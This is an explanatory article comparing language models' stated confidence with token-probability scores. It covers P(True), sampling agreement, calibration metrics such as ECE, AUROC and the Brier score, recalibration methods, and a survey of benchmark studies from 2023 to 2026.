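# Stated Confidence and Token Probabilities When Language Models Judge Their Own Answers

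## Two ways to get a confidence score from a language model

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them factual questions whose answers they often cannot check themselves. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Good scores help readers decide which answers to check and let automated systems pass doubtful cases to a person.

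There are broadly two ways to get a confidence score from a language model. One is to have the model rate its own answer in writing ("80% sure"). This is stated confidence, which research papers call verbalized or verbal confidence. The other is to read the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text, which gives a probability score. The two scores often differ for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, observe that studies comparing them also differ on which is better calibrated, meaning which more closely matches how often the answers are right.

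### Tokens, probabilities and chat models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

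Every token of a reply therefore comes with a probability, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can look it up. They can also feed in a question with an answer that the model did not write, and record the probability that the model gives each token of that answer. Users of commercial chatbots usually have fewer options. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, worked partly with closed models that offered no token probabilities, and had to estimate them from repeated samples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most people and programs that use a model see only its text, so they rely on what it writes about its confidence.

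A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so its probabilities estimate what would come next in similar documents. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by chat tuning, which is further training on instructions and human preferences. Tian and colleagues raise the concern that training on preferences encourages the model to concentrate probability on the answers people like best, rather than to match how often each answer occurs.

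Chat models also take input formatted with a chat template, a set of markers that divides the conversation into a user turn, which holds the question, and an assistant turn, where the model writes its reply. Some templates add standing instructions. Every later probability depends partly on these markers, so two researchers who score the same answer under different templates may get different numbers. Researchers can also use the markers to present the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) do in their experiments in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

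### One answer, three scores

Suppose a model is asked who the first president of the United States was, and it replies "George Washington". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses this question as its running example. The probabilities below are invented.

The answer probability comes from the tokens of the reply. Say the model gives "George" a probability of 0.50 after the question, and "Washington" a probability of 0.98 after "George". The probability of the whole string is the product, 0.49. For a question x and an answer y of m tokens, the general formula is

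p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Products shrink as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, although the model was fairly sure of every one of them. Most researchers therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the m-th root of the product:

answer probability = p(y | x)^(1/m)

For "George Washington", the geometric mean of the token probabilities is the square root of 0.49, or 0.70. After this correction for length, the score is no longer strictly a probability. If the six-token sentence "The first president was George Washington" has a string probability of 0.15, its geometric mean is 0.73. The two scores add up to more than 1, although the model can give only one of the replies at a time. Some studies use the probability of the first token instead, and multiple-choice tests commonly use the probability of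 the option's letter.

To compute P(True), one shows the model the question together with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues use, the prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False" and breaks off just before the verdict. Nobody needs to let the model write anything. One reads the probability of each verdict as the next token and divides:

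P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives P(True) as the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The division matters because some probability always goes to other tokens. If "True" gets 0.72, "False" gets 0.08 and everything else gets 0.20, then P(True) is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that first lists five answers sampled from the model, so that it can compare the proposed answer with alternatives.

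Stated confidence is the rating the model writes for its answer. Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for how likely that guess is to be right. The reply might be "George Washington" and then "0.95". They also test a two-step version, where the model answers first and rates its answer in a second round. Kim and Kang, who reuse the one-step prompt, extract the number after the label "Probability:" from each reply. They drop replies without a usable answer and rating, which in their worst case removed about a tenth of the replies.

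The rating may also be a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and tells the model which range each one covers. Without such ranges, researchers have to assign a number to each phrase. Tian and colleagues either take the numbers from a survey of 123 people or use how often the model was right when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions. Only the second method needs an answer key, and it gives the phrases a correction that raw probability scores don't get. This difference matters when a table includes both kinds of score.

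### What the model is asked, and how the reply is read

Getting a confidence score involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model produces an answer or judges one. The second is whether the researcher takes the score from token probabilities, written text, or the frequency of a reply over repeated samples.

| Task for the model | Read from token probabilities | Read from written text | Read from frequency over samples |
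|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an answer | answer probability | the answer itself, no score | sampling agreement |
| Judge an answer | P(True) | stated confidence | P(True), estimated from repeated verdicts |

P(True) asks the model to judge an answer, as stated confidence does, but takes the score from token probabilities, as answer probability does. A study that compares only stated confidence with answer probability changes both the task and how the score is obtained. If stated confidence does better, the reason may be that judging an answer draws out better information than producing one, that written ratings are better than token probabilities, or both. Adding P(True) helps to separate these explanations, though not perfectly, because a true-or-false question still differs from a request for a percentage.

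Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer:

agreement(y) = (samples that mean the same as y) / (all samples)

Matta and colleagues draw 16 samples per question, use a language model to group those that mean the same, and leave out refusals and replies that ran out of space. Tian and colleagues draw ten and return the most common answer. The conditional probability they report for an answer is the share of samples that agree on it, and they also estimate P(True) from samples. With ten samples, the score can move only in steps of 0.1. They tried twenty samples with one model, and its calibration did not meaningfully improve.

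Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense use one more hybrid method. They ask the model for a percentage, but instead of taking the rating it would write, they read the probability it assigns to every possible rating from 0% to 100%. The mean of these ratings, weighted by their probabilities, is the rating-token average.

### Why a true answer can have a low probability

In the example, the string "George Washington" had a probability of only 0.49, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model was uncertain about the answer. If the reply "Washington" has a probability of 0.30 and full sentences that name him have the 0.15 mentioned above, the three wordings together have a probability of 0.94. Each wording looks uncertain only because the probability is split among them.

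Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers. Their paper, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, distinguishes uncertainty over tokens from uncertainty over claims. Someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing a view about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already studied how different wordings of the same answer split probability in multiple-choice tests where the model scores each option as a string. For example, "computer" and "PC" can name the same thing, and if only one of them is a listed option, the other still takes some of its probability.

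*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition. For each answer choice, it subtracts the probability of the listed string from the combined probability of all its synonyms, then adds up the differences across all choices. For "George Washington" the difference is 0.94 − 0.49, or 0.45. The paper also shows that competition cannot change which option wins if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the two leading options. Even then, the winner's probability is too low to serve as a confidence score. The geometric mean does not solve this problem, because it corrects for the length of an answer and not for its synonyms.

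One remedy is to list the options in the prompt and have the model reply with a letter, so that each answer has only one wording. Kadavath and colleagues say that showing the model the choices before it picks is crucial for calibration. For open questions, another remedy is to add up the probabilities of many paraphrases of an answer. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work that generated paraphrases by translating answers into another language and back, but they note that a complex claim has too many possible wordings to list. Sampling agreement avoids the need for a list by grouping the answers that the model produces.

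All of these methods except the list of options fail on some questions. For example, Lin and colleagues' test includes requests to name any prime number below 208, and there are 46 correct answers. A model that could identify all 46 and was equally likely to give any of them would assign each a probability of about 0.02, even though each is correct. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because each prime is a different answer.

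An answer's probability can also overstate how likely it is to be correct. A popular misconception is a likely continuation of many texts, so a model trained to predict text may give it a high probability although it is false. Matta and colleagues distinguish the model's credence that an answer is correct from the rate at which the model generates that answer. The two are equal only under an assumption that work on sampling usually leaves unstated. Even the 0.94 for all wordings of "George Washington" is the rate at which this model would name him, and not necessarily its credence that the answer is correct.

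P(True) and stated confidence avoid the problem in principle. In both, the model judges a claim that has already been stated, so synonyms and other correct answers need not lower the score. Only a comparison with the facts can show whether the model's judgement is accurate.

### How to measure whether a score is any good

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level,

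Pr(answer is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Scores are overconfident when they are higher than the actual share of correct answers and underconfident when they are lower. Calibration depends on the set of questions, so a score that is well calibrated on a whole benchmark may be poorly calibrated on its law questions or the hardest tenth of its questions.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by their score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the mean score there. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

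ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

A lower ECE is better, and 0 is perfect, but a low ECE is easy to get. Matta and colleagues describe a confidence score that is the same for every question and equals the model's overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures exactly what that constant score lacks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

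AUROC = Pr(score of correct > score of wrong) + ½ × Pr(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

The Brier score responds to both level and order. It is the mean squared difference between the score s and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

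Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (s − o)²

A lower Brier score is again better, and a confidence score of 0.5 on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true frequencies gives the best expected result. ECE does not guarantee this, as the constant score shows.

Papers define their metrics differently, which matters when comparing figures across them. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin instead of using bins of equal width. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, while Matta and colleagues use 20 bins and take the root of the mean squared gap. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC, and it goes up when the model simply gets more answers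 right. ECE can also be a poor fit for some scores. As Kim and Kang note, it treats every score as a probability of being correct, which a geometric mean of token probabilities need not be.

### Ten invented answers

An invented example shows how these metrics can give conflicting results. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its stated confidence is 0.95 on eight answers, five of them correct, and 0.65 on the other two, one of them correct. Its probability score is 0.35 on five answers, all correct, and 0.15 on the other five, one of them correct.

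For stated confidence, the upper group has an accuracy of 5/8, or 0.625, which is 0.325 below its rating. The lower group has an accuracy of 0.50, which is 0.15 below its rating. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.29. For the probability score, the gaps are 0.65 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.35. Stated confidence has the lower ECE, so it is better calibrated.

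The probability score ranks correct answers above wrong ones much more reliably than stated confidence does. Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Under stated confidence, the correct answer has the higher rating in 5 pairs, the two tie in 16, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 3. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (5 + 8) / 24, or 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Under the probability score, the correct answer ranks higher in 20 pairs and ties in the other 4, so the AUROC is 22 / 24, or 0.92. The probability score also has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.29 versus 0.33), mainly because stated confidence was 0.95 for three wrong answers, each of which adds about 0.90 to the total before averaging.

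ECE doesn't capture this because, for each score, every group errs in the same direction. ECE therefore reduces to the distance between the mean score and the accuracy, regardless of which answers received the high scores. With an accuracy of 0.60, that distance is 0.29 for stated confidence (mean 0.89) and 0.35 for the probability score (mean 0.25). But which answers receive the high scores matters a good deal in practice. Someone who acted only on the five answers with the higher probability score would be right every time, while someone who acted on the answers rated 0.95 would be wrong three times out of eight.

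### What recalibration can repair

The probability score in the example is far too low, but the error follows a regular pattern, so it is easy to correct. Recalibration does this without changing the model. It uses examples with known outcomes to fit a function from old scores to new ones, then applies that function to the scores of new answers.

The best-known method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Guo and colleagues choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the outcomes in a held-out set. On one image classifier this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and across their image tasks it did better than methods with many more parameters. Kadavath and colleagues found that a T of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a chat-tuned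 language model on three tests.

Temperature scaling does not work in the ten-answer example, and the reason is instructive. If all one has is a single score s per answer, its logit is log(s / (1 − s)), which is negative for any score below 0.5. Dividing a negative number by a positive T leaves it negative, so no temperature can lift 0.35 above 0.5, although all five answers at 0.35 were correct. The best-fitting T is about 4. It moves the two scores to 0.46 and 0.39 and makes ECE slightly worse, at 0.37. (With the logits of many answer options at hand there is no such ceiling: a leading option at 0.35 can rise above 0.5 as its rivals shrink.)

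Platt scaling removes the ceiling by adding a shift. It multiplies the logit by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where b is 0. With a = 5.36 and b = 7.91, the scores 0.35 and 0.15 become 0.99 and 0.20, very close to the true rates of 1.00 and 0.20. Isotonic regression, another standard method, fits a step function that never decreases, and here it matches both rates exactly.

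| Score | Values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Probability score | 0.35 and 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.625 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Probability score after isotonic regression | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A map that always increases keeps the answers in the same order, with two small exceptions in practice. Isotonic regression may merge neighbouring scores into a tie. Temperature scaling over several options keeps their order within each question but can change how the questions rank by confidence, because the change in the top option's probability depends on the probabilities of the other options.

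The zeros in the table make both scores look better than they are, because the map was fitted and tested on the same ten answers. On new questions some error would remain, possibly a lot if the questions were of a different kind. But the difference in the Brier column does not depend on that. Once the levels are corrected, the Brier score is 0.08 for the probability score and 0.24 for stated confidence, the same as for a constant 0.6 on every answer.

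## Benchmark comparisons of stated confidence and probability scores

Since 2023, researchers have compared stated confidence with token probabilities on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and their results conflict. An early study found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities for chat models. Later studies mostly found that token probabilities or sampling agreement performed better, but they used other models, harder questions and different metrics.

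### The case for asking the model

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta. They drew 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and used all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, they had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 decide whether each reply matched the reference answer.

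For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 for stated confidence, 0.140 for answer probability and 0.164 for P(True). For GPT-4, it was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for answer probability. The table lists ECE for stated confidence, then for answer probability, using the prompt that asks for one guess and its probability.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
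| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 / 0.140 | 0.234 / 0.256 | 0.389 / 0.451 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.078 | 0.201 / 0.219 | 0.350 / 0.445 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.074 | 0.265 / 0.216 | 0.440 / 0.432 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.089 | 0.204 / 0.181 | 0.345 / 0.409 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.071 / 0.151 | 0.196 / 0.266 | 0.386 / 0.405 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases. The exceptions are Claude 1 and Claude 2 on SciQ and, narrowly, Claude 1 on TruthfulQA. But the choice of questions matters more than the choice of score. GPT-4's stated confidence is almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA and far too high on TruthfulQA, a difference of 0.33, while the largest gap between the two scores in the table is less than 0.10.

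P(True), like stated confidence, has the model judge an answer, yet for GPT-3.5 it had a higher ECE than answer probability on all three datasets. Judging an answer was therefore not enough by itself to improve calibration, although the comparison is imperfect because P(True) rated a single sampled answer, while answer probability rated the most common of ten. The timing of the request for a rating also seems to matter. When GPT-3.5 gave its rating in a second round, its ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.131, close to that of answer probability.

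After Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both scores, stated confidence kept its advantage, with the lower ECE in all 15 cases. The Brier score after the same scaling was better for stated confidence in 10 cases and for answer probability in 5. Four of those five were on TriviaQA, where the headline result looked strongest.

The results are split more evenly still on AUC, the paper's measure of ranking, with stated confidence ahead in 8 of 15 cases. On TriviaQA, answer probability scored higher than stated confidence for Llama-2-70B-Chat (0.865 against 0.793) and Claude 1 (0.915 against 0.839). Some of this gap may come from better answers rather than better confidence scores, because AUC rises with accuracy and the probability method returns the most common of ten answers, which may be right more often than a single reply.

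### Frequencies in place of token probabilities

For the closed models, both "probabilities" in these results are frequencies over repeated samples, not token probabilities, so the "answer probability" measures agreement among samples. Tian and colleagues appear to have used samples for Llama-2-70B-Chat as well, although anyone running that model can read its token probabilities directly.

Ten samples give a noisy estimate. If a model gives some answer 70% of the time, the share in ten draws has a standard error of about 0.14. The Claude frequencies are also distorted because Tian and colleagues kept each company's default settings, and Claude's default at the time was a top-p of 0.7. This setting limits sampling at each step to the most probable tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.72 therefore comes up every time, giving it a measured frequency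 of 1.00. All three exceptions in the table involve Claude models, even though one would expect this setting to make the Claude frequencies look overconfident.

Sampling also has an advantage over real token probabilities, because Tian and colleagues could group the answers by meaning so that synonyms did not split the score. It is therefore hard to say whether real token probabilities would have done better or worse. The study shows that asking for a rating often beat counting ten samples, but it did not test whether asking beats the model's token probabilities.

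### The case against asking

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, viewed stated confidence much less favourably. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and the open chat model Vicuna 13B on eight datasets. Most of these require reasoning rather than recall: arithmetic word problems, counting objects, working out dates, professional law and business ethics.

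When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, the models had an average ECE of 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna, 0.436 for Llama 2, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Their stated confidence was nearly always between 80% and 100%, however hard the question, and it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC, at 0.627, while the other four models scored between 0.513 and 0.564, barely above chance.

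These figures show that stated confidence was too high on such tasks, but not that another score would have been better, because the main results for the five models contain no probability scores. Only two smaller comparisons in the same paper test that.

One of them uses GPT-3.5 and sampling agreement, and so comes close to repeating what Tian and colleagues did with that model. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, drew five answers per question and used their agreement as the score. Averaged over five datasets, ECE was 0.187 for agreement and 0.250 for the rating attached to a single answer. AUROC was 0.730 and 0.564. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.927 for agreement and 0.548 for the rating. Here sampling wins clearly on both metrics, which is the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on factual questions. (A prompt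 asking for several guesses did bring the average ECE of stated confidence down to 0.178, slightly below that of agreement, though its AUROC was still lower.)

The other comparison, in an appendix, uses real token probabilities, but only from GPT-3. Xiong and colleagues computed the probability of the whole reply, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of only the tokens that give the final answer, such as "35" at the end of a calculation. They describe the AUROC gap as narrow, with 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for the token-probability methods.

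The paper does not explain how it calculated the two averages, and they seem to cover different prompts. The results for individual datasets come from two prompts, one asking for several guesses and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. The mean for stated confidence over both prompts is 0.522, while the mean for length-corrected probability is 0.605 under the several-guesses prompt alone. Stated confidence averages 0.542 under that prompt. Under the reasoning prompt, the means are 0.503 for stated confidence and 0.556 for length-corrected probability. Token probabilities still rank answers better, but by 0.05 to 0.06 rather than 0.08, and neither score ranks them well.

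Whether stated confidence or token probability has the lower ECE depends on which token probability is used. Under the several-guesses prompt, average ECE was 0.519 for stated confidence, 0.549 for length-corrected probability, 0.426 for the probability of the result tokens, and 0.224 for the uncorrected probability of the whole reply. The last figure is low mostly by accident. The probability of a long string is close to zero, and GPT-3 got only 12% of the arithmetic problems and 16% of the date problems right under this prompt, so a score near zero was close to the actual accuracy on those two sets. Under the reasoning prompt, accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose to 52.3%, and the ECE of the same score was 0.523, the same as if every answer had been assigned a probability of zero.

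### A test with real token probabilities from chat models

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used token probabilities from two closed OpenAI models, the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 Instruct, and from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Each model answered in a few words and added "certain" or "uncertain", so stated confidence had only two levels. The probability score was the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers by confidence in the same order as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

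To compare continuous probability scores with yes-or-no statements of confidence, Ni and colleagues picked a threshold and counted every answer on the confident side of it as "certain". They then measured alignment, the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. Alignment was higher for answer probability than for stated confidence in all four models, with ChatGPT scoring 0.674 and 0.525 respectively. Ni and colleagues conclude that token probabilities reflect what a model knows more accurately, but add that using them requires a threshold tuned on similar questions. They chose theirs to maximize alignment on a random fifth of the data.

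The tuning accounts for much of the result. These models got most questions wrong, so a rule that calls every answer "uncertain" would have high alignment without using any confidence score. The table includes this rule for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Always "uncertain" | Answer probability, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
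| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For the two open models, answer probability improves on the constant rule by only about 0.02. Tuning the threshold also builds in roughly how often the model is wrong, information the model was not given when it wrote "certain". Comparison with the constant rule also weakens the finding that both scores work better on obscure questions. When asked to name a child of a given celebrity's parent, ChatGPT was right 13% of the time and answer probability reached an alignment of 0.88, but the constant rule would have reached 0.87.

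Ni and colleagues also ran a fairer test that needs no threshold. They computed the rank correlation of each score with correctness, which is higher when right answers tend to have higher scores. On Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.35 for ChatGPT's answer probability and 0.19 for its stated confidence, with similar gaps for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Instruct. For Mistral, stated confidence had the higher correlation, at 0.28 compared with 0.23 for answer probability. Answer probability had the higher correlation in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. This is decent evidence that token probabilities ranked answers better than a two-level confidence label did. A rating from 0 to 100 might have narrowed the gap, since two levels leave most pairs of answers tied.

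### Comparisons from 2026

The models in these studies are several generations old. Three studies from 2026 use newer open models and score the same answers using both stated confidence and probabilities, so differences in accuracy between methods no longer affect the comparison.

The main comparison in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) covers five open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice and classification tests, with 500 questions per test and five wordings of each prompt. The probability score was the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters. For stated confidence, the researchers sent a follow-up message asking the model for a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

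On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the letter probability had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all five models. The gap was smallest for Gemma-3-4B (0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for the letter probability) and largest for Mistral-7B (0.707 and 0.125). An appendix gives slightly different gaps, all in the same direction. A second wording that asked for a percentage did not change the outcome for any model. Results were mixed on the four easier tests, where stated confidence often did as well or better.

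Accuracy explains much of this contrast. The five models got 16% to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and their average rating was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. For four of them, the ECE of stated confidence equals that difference to within 0.001, so ratings were too high at practically every confidence level. A model that gives high ratings everywhere will have a much larger ECE on a test it mostly fails than on one it mostly passes. This comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the models rated their right answers higher than their wrong ones.

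Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured how much ECE depends on the definition of the probability score. Using the raw probability of the letter, without the division, changes ECE by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. That is more than any gap between stated confidence and answer probability in Tian and colleagues' results. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, ECE was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it. Papers often report both versions under the same name.

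Matta and colleagues compared three scores for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. If the paper reports its figures in the order in which it lists its methods, stated confidence had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, P(True) had 0.700 and 0.596, and sampling agreement had 0.251 and 0.825.

The small difference between stated confidence and P(True) is perhaps the more interesting result. Both scores were at the extremes of the scale for most answers, and both were near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so reading the verdict from token probabilities did not make up for the model's poor judgement. Sampling agreement told them apart far better. These results cover only one model, and Matta and colleagues left out replies in which it declined to answer, which may have removed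 some cases where it correctly indicated that it lacked the answer.

They also tested more models on 200 questions each, without P(True). Eight of these have calibration results on SimpleQA, and sampling agreement beat stated confidence for six of them, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (calibration error of 0.318 against 0.817). The two exceptions are the smallest Llama models. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had a calibration error of exactly 0.000 for stated confidence, but a good calibration score can mean little. The missing AUROC in its row implies that it got no question right, in which case the error can be zero only if it rated every answer at zero.

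The third study, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), examines machine translation rather than question answering. Two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translated from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Human annotators had marked the faulty passages in each translation, so every token counts as correct or incorrect. Token probabilities might be expected to be a poor guide to correctness in translation, because a sentence usually has many good translations and the probability is split among them.

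They read two scores from the model's probabilities. One was the probability of each token, and the other was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at that point:

entropy = − Σ over tokens t of p(t) × log₂ p(t)

An entropy of 0 means that one token has all the probability. For stated confidence, four prompts asked the model, in a separate conversation, to rate each word or token of the translation with either a number or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The model was not told that the translation was its own. A fifth prompt asked for a list of doubtful passages.

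| Score | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy, rescaled | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated number per word | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Stated label per word | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

F1 measures how well a score identifies incorrect tokens. It combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and higher is better. For both models, entropy is the best calibrated score, stated labels are about as well calibrated as token probability, and stated numbers are worse. The stated scores find errors better than the probability scores with Llama3-70B and about equally well with Aya23, but all of the F1 values are low.

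Unlike in the earlier studies, all of the scores that Marashian and colleagues plotted for Llama3-70B were too low, rather than too high, where they were miscalibrated. Flagging tokens at random, at the rate at which errors occur, gives an F1 about equal to that rate. Their random baseline had an F1 of 0.04 to 0.06, so around 95% of tokens were probably correct. With so few errors, a score that was high everywhere would have been well calibrated. The low ECE of entropy therefore does not show that it finds the errors, and its F1 of 0.13 suggests that it mostly does not.

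### Access to token probabilities and the newest models

The choice of score in these studies often depended on what a company let its customers see. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues described GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as returning only text, so they tested token probabilities on GPT-3 instead. A year later, Ni and colleagues could get the probability of each generated token from two versions of GPT-3.5. In 2026, Marashian and colleagues wrote that closed models often return token probabilities and a short list of the most probable alternatives, but they used open models because closed ones cost too much.

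A list of the top tokens and their probabilities is enough for some scores but not others. It gives the answer probability of whatever the model wrote. P(True) needs the probabilities of "True" and "False", and Matta and colleagues had to drop replies in which neither word was among the top tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee divide the answer letter's probability by the total for all valid letters, which requires every option to be on the list. They requested the top 200 tokens from models running on their own hardware, but all the letters appeared for only 79% of MMLU-Pro questions, although the missing letters had very little probability.

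Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when models reason before they answer. The final answer usually follows a long argument for it, so its tokens may be nearly certain given the preceding text. Karmakar and Chatterjee instead read the first token of the reply, which the reasoning has not yet influenced. They note that neither version of their score measures the probability of the answer that a reasoning model finally gives.

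None of these three studies includes a leading commercial model of 2026. The largest models they test are 70-billion-parameter models and small commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Matta and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, reports calibration error as one of its central metrics. This error measures how far one score is from a model's accuracy on very hard questions, but finding out whether a different score from the same model would be closer requires computing both.

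### What a comparison of this kind can establish

| Study | Models | Scores compared | Metric | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | five chat models of 2023 | stated confidence, sampling agreement | ECE | stated confidence in 12 of 15 cases |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | stated confidence, sampling agreement | ECE and AUROC | sampling agreement, with the same reasoning prompt |
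| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3 | stated confidence, length-corrected answer probability | AUROC | answer probability, by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Ni and colleagues | two GPT-3.5 models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B | "certain" or "uncertain", answer probability | alignment | answer probability for all four, with a tuned threshold |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | five open models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | stated confidence, probability of the option's letter | ECE | letter probability on MMLU-Pro, mixed on easier tests |
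| Matta and colleagues | one Qwen reasoning model | stated confidence, P(True), sampling agreement | calibration error and AUROC | sampling agreement, with P(True) slightly ahead of stated confidence |
| Marashian and colleagues | Aya23, Llama3-70B | stated confidence per word or token, token probability, entropy | ECE and F1 | entropy on ECE, depends on the model for F1 |

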